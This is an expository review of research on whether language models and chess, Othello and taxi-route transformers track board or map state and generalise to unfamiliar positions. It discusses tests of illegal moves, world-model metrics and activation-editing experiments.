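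They repeated the last stage seven times, and Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. The method resembles AlphaZero's, because the system searches during training and then learns to give the result without searching. By the end of the question training, Queen could also answer questions about the moves available in a future position with 96% accuracy. So it could follow a given line and describe the resulting board, although finding a good line is harder.

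Queen's strength depends heavily on Leela, which alone still plays better than Queen. The researchers tested this dependence on the early version, rated 1782, by replacing Leela with a written list of where every piece stood. The system then lost all 32 games, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles, down from 73.9%. The paper lists a rating of 514 for this version, which is just the value it assigns to a system that loses every game. Nobody reports the same test on the finished system.

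Keeping Leela but skipping the question training was just as damaging. The system again lost every game, and its puzzle score fell to 1.3%. So a strong chess network was not enough; the language model first had to learn to read it.

The comparison with ordinary language models shows that the ability to find a move and the ability to explain it don't always occur together. In the table, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. The concept score measures how accurately the explanation uses ideas such as forks and pins, from 1 to 5.

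| System | Rating | First move not a mistake, tactical puzzles | Whole predicted line free of mistakes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

Queen is much better at choosing the first move but only slightly better at predicting a whole line. When its first move was sound, the rest of its line was also sound about 75% of the time, compared with about 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. Its lines may have been longer, which would give it more chances to go wrong. But its explanations also misused chess concepts more often than those of the two leading models it beat. (Sol was the judge for that score, which may have favoured its own explanations.)

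Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen was just copying Leela's choice and making up a rationale for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen picked Leela's top choice 46.2% of the time. They take this as a sign that Queen uses Leela's representations to make its own selection. The result shows that Queen doesn't copy Leela exactly, but an imperfect reading of Leela's activations would also produce disagreements, and in these positions they would barely weaken its play. The test also doesn't show whether Queen's choice depends on the reasons it writes.

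### Does written reasoning answer the sceptic?

Recent results are good evidence against the sceptical claim that language models can't work out chess moves. Models that write before they move can beat most amateurs, and the best of them predict a whole line without a serious mistake in about two-thirds of tactical puzzles. This would be hard to do from memorised openings.

These results are much less relevant to the claim that learning to predict moves doesn't produce reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning has usually had further training that rewards correct answers. In the chess studies, researchers also gave the model the board and, in C1's case, a list of legal moves. Queen includes a network that learned from self-play. Any of these could supply something that prediction alone did not.

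Written reasoning can still count as reasoning, just as it does when a person needs paper to do a long multiplication. If the written lines determine the move, then the model and its text together consider the consequences of alternative moves, even if no single forward pass does. The system that reasons is then the whole process of writing and reading, which is different from the network that names a move immediately.

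A network trained only on move records can't calculate ahead in writing, because its vocabulary has no words for comparing one line with another. A separate program could have the network generate several continuations and then choose the most promising. But the program would be doing the comparison, and the continuations would show what players usually do, including their mistakes. Any reasoning the network itself does about consequences has to happen inside the forward pass.

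## How play holds up in unfamiliar positions

A bishop moves diagonally whether the position comes from a famous opening or the pieces were placed at random. A player who knows the rules may choose weaker moves in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't make more illegal ones.

The rate of illegal moves in odd positions is a good test of whether an ability carries over to them. Move quality is harder to interpret, because an odd position may also be difficult.

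### From known openings to scattered pieces

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran this test on commercial language models. They couldn't see the training data, so they estimated how familiar a position was from the way it came about. They used 500 positions of each of these kinds:

- Positions from well-known openings, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games.
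- Positions reached by ten random legal moves from each side and absent from the database. Most of the pieces are still on the board, and parts of the position look normal.
- Random placements, in which a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It discarded boards that broke the rules or on which the game was already over.

The models were GPT-3.5 (released in March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Each ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and GPT-5 also ran with moderate reasoning. The models had to name the best move and then justify it in at most three sentences.

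Pleiss and colleagues measured centipawn loss with Stockfish, capping it at 1,000 and giving every illegal move the full 1,000. They had two baselines: a program that picks a legal move at random, and Leela with its search program, limited to two seconds per position. Leela made no illegal moves and lost 25 centipawns per move on average. The language models made illegal moves at these rates:

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random placements |
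|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The GPT figures are for moves in UCI notation and the others for moves in ordinary chess notation. Each model gave its move in both, and the GPT models' overall rates differ by a few percentage points between them.)

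The random player makes only legal moves, so the penalty for illegal moves made most of the GPT results worse than random play. Among the results without moderate reasoning, the only exception was GPT-5 in known openings. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also compared the legal moves alone. In known openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the random player's loss. In random placements, the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than the random player's.

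Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss in random placements by 65%, to 299 centipawns per move, which is still about the value of a knight or bishop. In known openings, the average loss was 12 centipawns.

### Is reasoning an amplifier of memory?

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mostly amplifies what a model has memorised. One of their arguments is that 1,000 tokens of output reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in known openings but by only 3.8% in random placements.

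This measure can't support the conclusion. It divides the total percentage reduction by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per random placement, compared with 3,400 per opening. Even if it had played every random placement perfectly, the 100% reduction would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, which is lower than its score for openings.

They also report that progress in random placements is slowing. The average loss there fell by 9.1% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 5.7% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while in known openings it fell by about 70% each time. But GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning in these comparisons. With moderate reasoning, its loss in random placements was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's, so the slowdown applies only to models that answer with little or no reasoning.

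### What random placements test

When pieces are placed at random, the player whose turn it is often starts in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. This happened in 54% of the random placements, compared with 3.4% of the positions reached by random moves and 0.4% of the openings. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random placements where it was in check, but in fewer than 1% of the others. Almost all its illegal moves therefore came from overlooking a check or failing to answer it properly.

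That is still a failure to apply a rule, since the rule about check is the same in every position, but it's much narrower than the overall figure of 12.4% suggests. GPT-4o had wider problems, because even when it wasn't in check, its rate of illegal moves (in ordinary chess notation) rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% in random placements.

Some of the errors may come from misreading the board. The models received each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board one row at a time, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The row r3k3, for example, has a black rook, three empty squares, the black king and three more empty squares. To see whether a white rook on e1 gives check, a model has to find the fifth square in each of the eight rows. The way a model splits text into tokens may make this harder, because a common row might form a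 few familiar tokens while an unusual one breaks into fragments.

Language models misread unfamiliarboards. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, then rotated each board by 180 degrees and asked again. The rotation leaves the value of the position essentially unchanged, but it often puts pieces on squares where they rarely stand. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. Of these refusals, 818 included the false claim that one side had more than one king.

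Reading the board is a much smaller problem in ordinary positions, at least for models that reason first. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested basic skills such as listing the pieces, detecting checks and finding legal moves, and GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% right. *ChessArena* reports that reasoning models identify pieces and their legal moves almost perfectly. But *ChessQA* also found that GPT-5 sometimes hallucinated pieces, and that scores rose considerably when the prompt listed the pieces.

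Pleiss and colleagues reply that a system with robust reasoning should be able to work through an unfamiliar string one character at a time. This is reasonable to expect of a model that can use thousands of tokens, but less so of one that must answer immediately. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning rarely broke a rule unless it was in check, so it could probably read most of the boards when it could reason first. A direct test would be to give models the same random placements as plain lists of pieces. Pleiss and colleagues leave other ways of presenting the board to future work.

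The required format also affected the scores because it put the move before the explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had no space to reason before choosing a move. Claude often wrote free text first anyway, and in 200 of the 500 random placements it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Cut-off answers without a legal move counted as illegal. Leaving out all cut-off answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%, although the remaining positions may have been easier.

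Karvonen's network played badly after random moves partly because those moves made the game look like one between weak players. This could also be part of why language models that answer immediately play worse after random moves.

The 12.4% is the only result for a model with room to reason, and it comes from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Pleiss and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 only at their lowest reasoning settings, and did not test the stronger models that now play full games at ratings above 2000.

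### A small network that beats larger ones at puzzles

Many claims about chess-playing language models rest on puzzles, which are much less strange than random placements. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, asked how much a good puzzle score reveals. (This is Ethan Tang, who did not work on C1, the puzzle-solving model described earlier.)

Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with the best move. It reads and writes one character at a time and produces no explanations. One version, Woodpecker, learned from 13.3 million Lichess puzzle positions. Another, Beaver, learned from 54,681 positions in games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. A third, Chimera, learned from both.

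The main test used 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves, which gave 600 positions to solve. Tang compared KinGPT with ChessGPT, a chess-trained language model with three billion parameters.

| Model | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 2.2% | 28.3% |

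Chimera also found the first move in 70.3% of puzzles across 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1. Tang didn't have C1's exact test puzzles, so the two results come from different samples of the same themes. KinGPT also generated far fewer tokens, about 10 per puzzle.

A network that has never seen a sentence about chess can solve beginners' puzzles better than models that can discuss the game. This makes a puzzle score weak evidence that a model understands chess more broadly. Puzzles are also unusual positions, because each has a winning move to find. In a mate in one, that move always gives check, so a preference for checks would help. A model could learn many such regularities without learning to judge an ordinary position.

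Tang goes further and argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models, but the experiments don't establish this. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so it wasn't recalling exact positions. Nobody looked inside the network to see how it chose its moves, so it might have learned some look-ahead, as Leela apparently did. Tang also says that KinGPT can't do anything beyond puzzles, but reports no tests of it in ordinary positions or full games.

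Beaver's failure doesn't establish that skill at ordinary positions fails to carry over to puzzles, because Woodpecker had about 244 times as many training positions. If each position and its move take up about 70 characters, Beaver went through its training set roughly 6,500 times, which would make it more likely to memorise the answers. A fair comparison would train both versions on the same number of positions.

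Tang also found that scores can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. ChessGPT's developers had reported that telling the model the number of moves to mate raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. In Tang's test, the same hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%. RedPajama, the general model from which ChessGPT was built, gave legal moves 19.3% of the time without the hint and 3.1% with it. The hint doesn't change which moves are legal, so it should not have had this effect on a model that was applying the rules.

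### A chess transformer on boards it never trained on

The best evidence that rules can carry over to unfamiliar positions comes from *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025). They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The network receives a position in FEN and chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

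Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as boards with three white queens or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same colour. They could therefore be sure that such boards were new to the network, whereas Pleiss and colleagues could only estimate how new a position was to commercial models. The researchers also tested the network on stranger boards of their own.

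| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles on boards of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

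The network still followed the rules well in the unfamiliar puzzles. All four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it is shielding its own king. The network moved legally in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

The boards full of knights resemble Pleiss and colleagues' random placements, but Black has only a king on the knight boards, so White can never be in check or have a pinned piece. Most of GPT-5's errors arose in those situations. The network's illegal moves on the knight boards therefore came from something more basic, such as moving onto a square that another white piece already occupied.

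Good judgement carried over less reliably. In shuffled starting positions, the network opened by moving the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish. It seems to have kept its usual openings even though the pieces behind the pawns had changed places. The 2.0% for the boards full of knights is harder to interpret, because White's advantage is so large that many moves probably win.

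Full games show the loss in strength more clearly. Against the same five weak levels of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess but only 36% in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Its Lichess ratings for the two were almost identical, at 1550 and 1571, but they are hard to compare because people made up 14% of its opponents in one and 57% in the other. Ruoss and colleagues had earlier found that a network with nine million parameters was rated 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

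Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it won only 76 of 500 games against weak versions of an engine built for such variants. In the 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, they describe the network's rule-based reasoning as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

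This is strong evidence against the claim that a transformer can follow the rules only in positions similar to its training data. It is less direct evidence about next-move predictors, because the network received the current board and learned from an engine's choices. It also trained on hundreds of millions of examples of FEN, far more than a general language model is likely to get. This may explain much of the difference between its results and those of Pleiss and colleagues.

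General language models also have trouble when the rules change. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on atomic chess, a variant in which a capture blows up the neighbouring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in standard chess is a blunder under atomic rules. In the same positions, the models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much expected win rate under atomic rules as under standard ones. More reasoning reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move would fail and then played it.

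These positions are a worst case, because the researchers chose ones where familiar habits conflict with the new rules. The effect was hidden in positions not chosen this way, so a test drawn from ordinary atomic games could have missed the problem.

### How people manage

Human players also lose some of their skill when the pieces are arranged in unusual ways, as in the recall experiments that Gobet and Simon reviewed. A master would probably choose weaker moves than usual if the pieces were placed at random, so the fact that a language model also plays worse isn't enough to distinguish it from a person.

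Following the rules should depend less on familiarity. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. The pieces appeared either as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups erred less than 1% of the time with either notation.

The comparison is imperfect because the experiment used a simplified task and changed how the pieces looked, whereas random placement changes where they stand. Pleiss and colleagues did not give the 1,500 positions to human players. A fair test of human players would let them see a board, or at least draw one, because few are used to reading FEN.

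The experiment supports the expectation that people who know the rules will need more time in an unfamiliar setting but will still apply them correctly. GPT-5 also took longer, using about five times as many tokens for a random placement as for a known opening, but it still chose an illegal move more than a fifth of the time when it was in check.

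## Whether a failure shows a missing model or an unused one

Suppose a blindfold chess player moves a rook through a pawn. The player may not know how rooks move, or may have forgotten the pawn. An onlooker could find out which by telling the player where all the pieces stand. If the illegal moves stop, the player knew the rules and had lost track of the board.

A language model's illegal moves, such as those GPT-5 makes when in check, have the same two possible explanations. Researchers have pursued this question furthest with a model of taxi routes. The dispute over that model began with a formal test that also applies to board games.

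### Testing for states through behaviour

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that needs only a model's predictions, not its activations. It works for any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as chess or Othello. The test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both.

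That continuation may be several moves long. Compare these two ways of starting a chess game:

1.e4 e5

1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8

Both records leave the pieces on the same squares with White to move, and the same next moves are legal after each. But in the longer game both kings have moved, so neither player can castle any more. The difference first matters in a continuation such as Nf3 Nc6, Bb5 a6, O-O, where White castles on the fifth half-move. A model that ignored the earlier king moves would still pass any test that covered only the next move.

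Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because the columns are rarely full. They prove that a model that predicts next moves perfectly in every state has recovered all the rules, but the random program shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without recovering any of them.

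In the test, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. To measure compression, the test takes two histories that lead to the same state, has the model generate 30 continuations of one, and checks whether the model accepts them after the other. A single rejection fails the pair, and compression precision is the share of pairs that pass. This standard is strict, because a model that handled 98% of continuations correctly would still fail nearly half the pairs if the continuations were independent.

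The distinction test uses pairs of histories that lead to different states, and the shortest continuations that are legal after only one history in each pair. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the right history and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of continuations the model accepts after only one history that the real rules also allow after only that history. A model has to do well on both compression and distinction, since one that accepted every continuation after every history would have perfect compression and zero distinction recall.

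### Two Othello models, two verdicts

Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT. They also let the models play whole games and sometimes replaced a model's move with a random legal one, which they call a detour. The last column shows how many games stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
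|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic (random legal) games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The model trained on synthetic games behaves almost exactly like a system that tracks the board. This behavior supports the probing results without relying on a probe.

The test that gave the championship model 0.00 is stricter than it looks. Strong players choose some legal moves very rarely, and how rarely may depend on the opening. If 1.2% of them would play a move after one history and 0.8% after another, an ideal predictor of their games would fail the compression test on that pair of histories. The test boards also came from simulated random games, which are very different from championship games.

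The failures after detours are harder to explain away, because people make legal moves even in odd positions. With a 1% chance of a detour per move, the championship model made an illegal move in 34% of its games. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one detour, so a single detour was usually enough to cause an illegal move. This model had far less training data, and the original probes also recovered the board from it less accurately, so it probably never learned to track the board well.

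### A taxi model with an impossible map

A taxi route, like a game record, lists moves from which a reader has to work out the current position. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which in their data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the starting point and destination, then a series of compass directions such as N or SW. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

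More than 99% of each model's top-ranked turns were legal. The random-walk model also seemed to represent its location, since a probe could read the current intersection 99% of the time. Its distinction scores were nearly perfect, but its compression precision was only 0.50. When the researchers compared only the next turn after each pair of histories, the model scored 100%.

They then tried to draw the map implied by the model's routes. They had the model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and traced them on the real map. Whenever a turn was impossible, a program added the street that let the route continue longest. The finished map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

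As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map, rather than having the right map and making occasional mistakes.

The control rules out isolated random slips, but the driver could still have a perfect map and be wrong about the current street. Such a driver would take turns that make sense somewhere else. These errors would form patterns, and a program that assumed the driver was right about the current street could only explain them by adding strange streets that don't exist.

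### A second look inside the taxi model

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas argued in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this was largely what had happened. For each intersection, they averaged the same random-walk model's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern characteristic of that place. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

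They then changed the taxi's represented position. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so the right move is north. From the intersection just east of the destination, the right move would be west. The researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for the other intersection, but left the route in the input unchanged. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time with patterns for random intersections. Like the disc edits in Othello, this shows that the model uses the position the researchers read.

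The model also represents how the streets connect. Given the model's activations and a legal move, a linear probe identified the intersection the move would lead to with 89.2% accuracy, even for starting points excluded from the probe's training. A separate part of the activations represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that part, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the model's success in reaching distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. Finding legal moves and finding useful ones depended on different representations, and the same may well be true of chess networks.

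### Why a good map produced bad routes

The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as lists of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation between them lies in 244 dimensions, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. Usually the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to stand out. When it weakens and the background noise grows, the pattern for a different intersection can become more active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Hinton's network for mapping strings of letters to meanings made a similar error when it lost a unit and produced the exact meaning of another string.

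Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal became especially weak late in a route when the destination was still far away. A destination was typically nine moves from the start in the training data, but 32 in the routes used to draw the map. Situations with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go made up 0.1% of ordinary routes and 5.4% of situations in the harder test. They produced 57% of the routes that ended in an illegal move.

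Many confusions were harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A model that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal move, and its record of earlier positions can help it recover its correct location.

As a final check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. This raised the share of test routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two-thirds of the failures. It also raised success in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69.

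They also explain the low compression score differently. In all 146 pairs of histories, the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both histories, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination, compression precision fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. The model had represented that the two histories met, and its errors came later, during the long continuations.

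A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can predict the same wrong continuations for two histories. A smaller taxi model had a compression precision of 0.40 early in training, when only 1.8% of its routes were free of illegal moves.

### What the repair leaves open

The researchers worked out the taxi's true position by following its moves on the real map, then gave the model that position. This is like telling the blindfold player where the pieces stand. The result shows that the model can find a legal move when given the position, but not that it can always work out the position itself. Much of the dispute over next-move predictors is about whether they can work out the position from the moves.

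The random-walk model usually tracks its location well, since the researchers could read the correct intersection from its activations 99% of the time even in the harder test. The remaining errors are real tracking failures. Interference explains them, but it comes from the way the network stores its map rather than from an outside disturbance. Even after the repair, more than a quarter of the routes in the severe detour test failed.

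The good news about the map doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to all three:

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection read correctly by a probe | Intersections where position edits usually worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.9% |
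| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% |

The first column may understate what the shortest-route model represents. In a separate comparison, a trained probe correctly identified the model's current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaging method. But edits based on the probe worked even less often than edits based on the averages. The model represents some information about its position, but there is little evidence that it can use that information as part of a map.

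The behaviour of these models fits that diagnosis. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. When each turn carried a 10% chance of a random detour, only 8% of its routes were valid, while nearly all of the random-walk model's routes still were. The original criticism therefore seems right for two of the three models.

In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random data learned a better model of the world than those trained on good games or routes. Good games and routes cover only a narrow range of situations, so a model can predict them without learning what happens elsewhere. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference between the taxi models, because the one trained with altered street lengths processed more tokens in total than the random-walk model.

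### Carrying a model to a new task

A person who understands an Othello board can find legal moves and also do other tasks, such as saying who has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sequence models apply the structure of their training domain to new tasks.

A transformer trained on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not trained on. After additional training to predict the gravitational force on each planet, it made predictions that did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas found a different wrong law in each of five samples, and three of those laws did not include the distance between the planet and its sun. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

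Orbits are a hard case, though, because a sequence model may not need a notion of gravitational force to predict them. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately without one. Predicting legal moves depends much more directly on the board.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the models on a small number of examples. A model that relied on the board would tend to give the same label to two move histories that reached the same board, and to treat different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for matching boards, about the same as the 0.71 scored by a transformer with no Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling boards apart, worse than the other transformer's 0.84. Othello training did help a recurrent network, an older design, with matching boards, raising its score from 0.23 to 0.63.

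Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When they trained models to output the full board, their outputs often had errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. They describe such a model as recovering "enough of" the board to find those moves.

This result is compatible with the finding that a linear probe can read nearly every square in Othello-GPT. The two findings come from different networks. The new task also didn't require the networks to use the board, so a network that represented the board could still learn arbitrary labels from something else, such as the latest move. The result shows that the models didn't usually rely on the board to learn something new, not that they lacked a representation of it.

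The taxi model both grouped intersections by their legal turns and represented them separately. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller taxi model from the start of training and found that it learned the grouping first and distinguished individual intersections later. Still, poor transfer is a limitation. In Vafa and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models that scored better on the random-label test were also better at judging which player had more discs. Anyone who uses "competence" as Brooks does, for a range of related abilities, has good reason to count poor transfer against a model.

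### Representations that a model learns and doesn't use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, looked for what they call inert representations, which researchers can read but which play no causal role in the model's response. They assigned ordinary, unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave language models long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models' activations for the words gradually came to match the layout, as earlier work had found.

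In one experiment, the models had to name a possible next word. They did this reliably when they could continue the sequence directly, but struggled when the sequence was in a user's message and their reply came after a few formatting tokens. The layout was about as clear in the activations in both cases, and if anything slightly clearer where the models failed, so a missing layout did not cause the failure.

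In another experiment, the prompt contained the sequence and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it. The open-weight models reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. For the rule that moved one square down, picking a neighbour at random would have given 33%. When the researchers gave the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right. These models could therefore learn the rule from examples, at least to some extent, but had trouble combining it with a layout they had to infer.

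The difference between a missing representation and an unused one was less clear here. The activations for the same words reflected the layout less well in the examples than in the sequence. A model can evidently represent something well at one point in a text and poorly later, when it needs that representation. The same could happen with a chess position. A probe that recovers the board at the last move of a game record doesn't show that the model can still use that board after the format or task changes.

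Models that write out their reasoning did better, though not consistently. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models from 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they too had trouble mainly with the layout.

### Chess ability that depends on the prompt

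A chat model's reply also differs from a game record in its formatting tokens, and the format can matter a lot in chess. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it game records with a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. GPT-4, a chat model, couldn't get through a game against Carlini without a few illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an online post, puts the instruct model's strength at about 1800 to 2000 Elo.

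*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* also describes games against the ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5. When every message contained the complete record of the game so far, the model usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves. In two games played as a normal conversation, it could no longer find a legal move by move 8 in one and move 14 in the other. The full record clearly made a large difference. But the post goes too far in treating the longer games as proof that the model had fully internalised the rules, since in one of them the model tried to capture its own queen on move 33.

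In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish on weak settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well, while the others played poorly. In a reply to *Rauno's Shortform*, one reader relayed a suggestion that chat models could still play well but that the format kept them from using the ability.

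Dynomight's next experiments supported this. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that two changes to the prompt made GPT-4o almost as strong as the instruct model. One added three examples of a game record followed by a valid move, and the other had the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Willison also quotes an OpenAI paper that says GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher.

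Three examples can't teach a model chess, and a repeated record contains no new facts about the position. The ability must have been in GPT-4o's weights already, so its weak play in the usual format was poor evidence of what it could do. We can't tell exactly why the repetition helped, because it both made the text just before the answer look like an ordinary game record and gave the model many more forward passes. The recovered strength also doesn't show how GPT-4o chooses its moves. It might still rely largely on patterns.

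Carlini's games include a small example of the same thing. After an opponent castled kingside, written O-O, the model output "-O", which turned the move into O-O-O, or queenside castling. The model was finishing the opponent's move instead of making its own. Adding a space after the game record fixed the problem.

Another of Carlini's results is harder to interpret. He took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to construct bizarre but legal games that led to the same positions. The model solved only half as many puzzles after the bizarre games. He suggests that the strange moves may have led the model to imitate weak players or made it lose track of the board.

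Karvonen's later work makes the first explanation plausible, because editing a chess network's representation of skill recovered much of the strength the network lost after random moves. Nobody outside OpenAI could make such an edit to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but a count of illegal moves would have helped tell the explanations apart. A model that imitates weak players should choose bad but legal moves, while one that has lost track of the board should start making illegal ones. Carlini's puzzle score counts both kinds of move as failures.

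### When interference explains a failure

The competence defence is that a model has an ability but something else kept it from showing. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance allows for this. If the defence identifies the obstacle, we can test it by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the ability appears. The defence can fail this test, as in Firestone's example of the chimpanzee Nim, who never learned syntax even in sign language.

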